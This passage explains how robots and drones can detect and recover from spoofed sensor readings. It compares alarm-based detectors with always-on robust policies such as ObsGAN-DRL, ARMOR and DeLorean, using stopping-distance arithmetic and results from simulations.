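Suppose a robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and its detector needs ten altered readings, at ten readings a second. If the attack starts just after a reading, the tenth altered one arrives a second later, when the robot has already travelled 1.5 metres. It then needs time to respond and room to brake:

$$d=v\,(t_{\text{alarm}}+t_{\text{response}})+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

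Here $v$ is the speed and $b$ is the braking deceleration. The table assumes a response time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Total distance, alarm after ten readings | Total distance, alarm after three readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.63 m | 0.28 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.43 m | 0.73 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.40 m | 1.35 m |

If an attack hides a wall 2 metres ahead and the detector raises an alarm after ten readings, the fastest robot in the table still hits the wall at about 1.1 metres per second. If the detector raises the alarm after three readings, the robot stops 65 centimetres short, but a detector that fast will usually raise more false alarms.

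Slow attacks take much longer to detect. On the drones and ground robots that Dash and colleagues tested, a gradual attack on the GPS position could go undetected for 15 to 18 seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would cover 22 to 27 metres in that time. By then, braking distance hardly matters, and the harder problem is working out where the robot really is.

### What a false alarm costs

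The best response depends partly on how much harm it does when nobody is attacking.

| Response | What it needs | Harm from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A safe place to stop | Lost time for a floor robot, possibly a dangerous landing for a drone |
| Slow down | Stable control at low speed | Less lost time |
| Ignore one sensor | Knowledge of which sensor is wrong | Loss of accurate information |
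| Use a predicted or denoised reading | A good model and recent true readings | A small error that can grow if the alarm lasts |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Reliable inputs and a safe goal | A detour or an abandoned task |

Stopping is usually safe for a floor robot, but it can waste a lot of time. The three-in-a-row rule in the earlier example produced about 46 false alarms an hour. If each one stops the robot for five seconds, the robot loses almost four minutes an hour. Driving at half speed for those five seconds would halve the loss. Stopping also lets an attacker who can set off the detector at will keep the robot where it is.

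A drone has no reliably safe way to stop after an alarm. Hovering requires working position and attitude sensors, which may be under attack, and landing may put the drone somewhere dangerous or in the attacker's hands. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which fake satellite signals make a drone overestimate its altitude, so that it descends until it lands. If the drone were programmed to land at every alarm, detecting this attack would also make it land.

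After an alarm, ignoring only the attacked sensor works better than ignoring every sensor, provided the software can identify the right one. Dash and colleagues tested a recovery controller that ignored every sensor and relied on a model of the drone's motion. The drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 when attacked during takeoff, and touched down 15 metres from its destination when attacked during landing. In simulated attacks on a single sensor, this controller lengthened missions by 14.5%, compared with 2.4% when the software ignored only the attacked sensor. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues found the same advantage in their drone simulations, but it was slight. Ignoring accurate data can also be dangerous, for example if a map-based check discards the laser sector that contains a real person.

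The mildest response is to replace the suspect reading with a substitute, which let the simulated walkers with a denoiser tolerate frequent false alarms. However, the substitute must be free of the attack, and the predicted frames in Pong were often affected by it.

Engineers call the last option in the table a simplex architecture. A high-performance controller drives the robot until an alarm, and then a recovery controller steers it to a safe area. Somebody has to define that area before the mission, and it may not be safe by the time the alarm comes. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose having a language model choose a safe area from the camera image, such as an empty roof instead of a crowded one, but they have not yet evaluated this.

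A recovery controller should also do more than prevent a crash. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) attacked the gyroscope of a drone that was required to stay above 25 metres. An existing recovery controller kept the drone from crashing but flew it at 15 metres, where there could have been buildings.

### Correcting obstacle positions without an alarm

In *Robust motion planning for mobile robots under attacks against obstacle localization*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) avoid using detectors. They argue that engineers have to tailor each detector to particular attacks, and that detection errors trigger needless corrections. Their system, ObsGAN-DRL, corrects every obstacle position before the policy uses it, whether or not an attack is under way.

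The simulated robot receives a list of obstacles with their positions and velocities, either from its own sensors or in messages from other robots. The attacker falsifies only the positions. The correction comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other:

1. The generator receives an obstacle's previous position, its previous velocity and its newly reported position. It outputs a corrected position.
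2. During training, random numbers take the place of the reported position, to imitate an attack.
3. The discriminator receives real records and records that contain generated positions, and learns to tell them apart.
4. The generator learns to make that difficult while keeping its output close to the true position.

The generator's loss has one term for each of its aims:

$$L_G=\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D(\tilde z))\big]+\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\lVert z-\tilde z\rVert$$

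Here $z$ is a true record from the training batch $Z$, $\tilde z$ is the same record with the generated position, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of how likely a record is to be real. In use, the generator takes its own last output as the previous position. If an obstacle was 2 metres away and approaching at 1 metre per second, it should be 1.75 metres away after one time step of 0.25 seconds. The generator should output about 1.75 metres even if the attacker reports 3 metres.

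The attacks began at the fifth step of each drive. A disturbance attack added a random value to each position, and a replacement attack put a random value in its place. The random values came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Wu and colleagues compared the generator with a Kalman filter, which blends each reading with a forecast, and a particle filter, which keeps many weighted guesses. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal in 12,000 test cases with 1 to 10 obstacles.

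| Defence | No attack | Disturbance | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 68.3% | 52.2% |
| ObsGAN-DRL | 95.5% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| Kalman filter | Not reported | 69.4% | 69.3% |
| Particle filter | Not reported | 59.6% | 60.0% |

The success rate stayed at about 95% or higher when the random values came from two distributions not used to train the generator. The generator also helped two other planners. One was a conventional algorithm, whose success rate under disturbance rose from 17% to 91%. In a more realistic simulator, the team showed one drone avoiding two others under each type of attack. *GAN-Based Robust Motion Planning for Mobile Robots Against Localization Attacks* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a related method that addresses false readings of the robot's own position. ObsGAN-DRL assumes those readings are accurate.

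The training procedure suggests that the generator simply learned to ignore reported positions, rather than to recognise false ones. Random numbers carry no information about where an obstacle is, so the generator had little reason to use the reported position. It could do well by moving each obstacle along at its reported velocity. This fits the results, since the robot did slightly better when the reported positions were random (96.3%) than when they were correct (95.5%).

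If so, the defence depends on the velocities, which the attacks did not change. An attacker who reported a moving obstacle as stationary could make the robot's estimate off by a metre after four steps. A Kalman filter that gave more weight to its forecast might also have done much better than the one in the table.

The correction makes the robot perform worse when nobody is attacking. Collisions rose from 1.2% to 4.5% of attack-free drives, and with 11 to 14 obstacles, attack-free success fell from 82% to 67%. With 1 to 10 obstacles, the generator lowers the success rate by 3.3 percentage points on attack-free drives and raises it by 27.2 points on drives with a disturbance attack. At those rates, it improves overall success only if these attacks affect more than about one drive in nine.

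### Filtering every reading

Another defence that works without an alarm passes each observation through several filters at once. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, used three filters on a simulated car. One added a little random noise, one rebuilt the observation with an autoencoder, and one rebuilt it with principal component analysis. The policy received the average of the three outputs.

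The policy was a DQN with 25 input numbers. The table gives the average over 100 episodes for each condition in two tasks, highway driving and merging into traffic.

| Condition | Highway: reward | Highway: collisions | Merging: reward | Merging: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 30.6 | 3% | 11.9 | 1% |
| FGSM, no defence | 5.9 | 50% | 2.9 | 69% |
| FGSM, best single filter | 7.2 | 24% | 8.1 | 39% |
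| FGSM, all three filters | 18.4 | 9% | 11.5 | 2% |

(The best filter for each measure was not always the same one.)

The gain from averaging is surprisingly large. An average can be closer to the true observation than all three outputs only if their errors partly cancel. Mohan and colleagues suggest that the filters compensate for one another, but they have not yet tested this by removing the filters one at a time.

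The autoencoder and the principal component analysis learned only from clean driving, so their training data contained no FGSM attacks. But FGSM was the only attack tested, at a strength the paper doesn't state, so the results don't show how the filters would handle a different one. The attacker also calculated each perturbation for the policy without its filters. The paper doesn't test the filters on attack-free driving, so it doesn't show whether they worsen performance there, as ObsGAN-DRL did.

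The drone controller in *ARMOR* gives the policy a summary of the drone's condition that already takes the attack into account, rather than trying to restore the readings. Training has two stages. In the first, an encoder receives the drone's readings along with facts available only in a simulator, such as which sensor is under attack, by how much and for how long. It condenses them into a code of 20 numbers, and the policy learns to fly from that code. In the second stage, another encoder, the only one used in flight, learns to produce the same code from the last 200 time steps of ordinary readings.

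When training included all five types of sensor attack, the drone completed 83% to 94% of its simulated missions, depending on the sensor, and never crashed. RARL completed 78% to 92% and didn't crash either. The large differences came from withheld attacks. The results reported earlier were for training on GPS attacks alone, and the opposite test trained the controllers only on gyroscope attacks:

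| Withheld attack | ARMOR: missions completed | RARL: missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 70% | 5% |
| GPS and accelerometer | 55% | 5% |

ARMOR completed 87% of missions under GPS attacks when it had trained on them, 17 percentage points more than when it had not. A mission counted as complete if the drone ended within 5 metres of its goal, which is a loose standard for indoor flight. In attack-free training, policies with and without the encoder reached about the same reward, which suggests that the encoder does little harm to ordinary performance, although the paper gives no completion rate for attack-free missions. All the tests used one simulated drone.

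### Detectors or robust policies?

A robust policy has the advantage of not relying on an alarm. It doesn't need ten readings before it starts to help, and it can't stop the robot because of a false alarm. ARMOR also shows that such a policy can cope with some attacks that weren't in its training.

However, an always-on defence can make the robot drive worse when there is no attack, which is most of the time. It can also hide an attack from the people responsible for the robot. If the policy compensates for a spoofing device beside a corridor without alerting anyone, nobody will look for the device. This second problem is avoidable, since ARMOR's encoder already predicts the type of attack and could report it to an operator. The paper does not state how accurate those predictions are.

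A detector leaves the policy unchanged until an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that one switched on ObsGAN-DRL's correction in 80% of drives with a disturbance attack and in 5% of clean drives. The average loss on clean drives would fall from 3.3 points to about 0.2. The defence would then be worthwhile if attacks affected more than about one drive in 130, instead of one in nine. But if every drive came under attack, success would be about 90%, compared with 95.5% for the always-on version, because the detector would miss a fifth of the attacks. (The generator would also have to run in the background all the time, so that it had a true previous position to start from.)

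*SpecGuard* compares a recovery policy that flies the vehicle all the time with one that takes over only after an alarm. Dash and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train both versions to respect limits on altitude, distance from obstacles and the area of operation. The version that waited for an alarm needed a quarter of the training time and returned vehicles to a safe state three times as fast.

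I don't think this result shows that detection works in general, because the alarm came from existing detectors that the study did not evaluate, and the attacks affected only one sensor at a time.

 

### Combining the layers

A layered design starts with checks that need little computation and reserves drastic responses for strong evidence. Fixed rules reject impossible readings, and a learned detector then checks the rest. After an alarm, a diagnosis step identifies the suspect sensor, and a fallback controller takes over if the remaining sensors aren't enough to continue.

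The robot can also respond more strongly as evidence builds. Suppose it is again moving at 1.5 metres per second, slows to 0.5 metres per second after three suspicious readings, and stops only if the tenth confirms the attack. It would then travel 1.37 metres before stopping, 2 centimetres further than if it had braked to a stop after the third reading. If the suspicion clears, the robot has only slowed down briefly.

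Dash and colleagues tested several of these layers together in a system called DeLorean, though around a conventional controller instead of a learned policy. It works in four steps:

1. An existing detector raises an alarm when the difference between predicted and estimated motion is too large.
2. The diagnosis step checks each measured quantity for unusual changes over four consecutive time steps, and identifies the sensors responsible.
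3. The software replaces the states that depend on those sensors with estimates, which it calculates from stored data and a model of the vehicle. It keeps using the other sensors.
4. A recovery controller steers with this mixture until the attack ends.

The diagnosis step also provides a second check on the alarm. In simulated wind without an attack, three simpler diagnosis methods started a needless recovery in 15% to 20% of missions, compared with 5% for DeLorean. The average delay from needless recoveries fell from over 10% of mission time to about 1%. However, each method was tested on only 20 missions, so the recovery rates represent three or four missions for the simpler methods and one for DeLorean.

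On three real drones and a ground robot, DeLorean completed every mission when the attack affected up to three types of sensor, and 80% of missions when it affected all five. No vehicle crashed. The team imitated the attacks in software, left obstacles out of the missions, and counted a mission as complete if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination.

Recovery also depends on how quickly the detector catches an attack. DeLorean stores recent states in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, chosen to be long enough for its detector to catch the slow GPS attacks within a single window. An attack that went undetected for longer could also corrupt the stored states, and recovery would then start from a false position.
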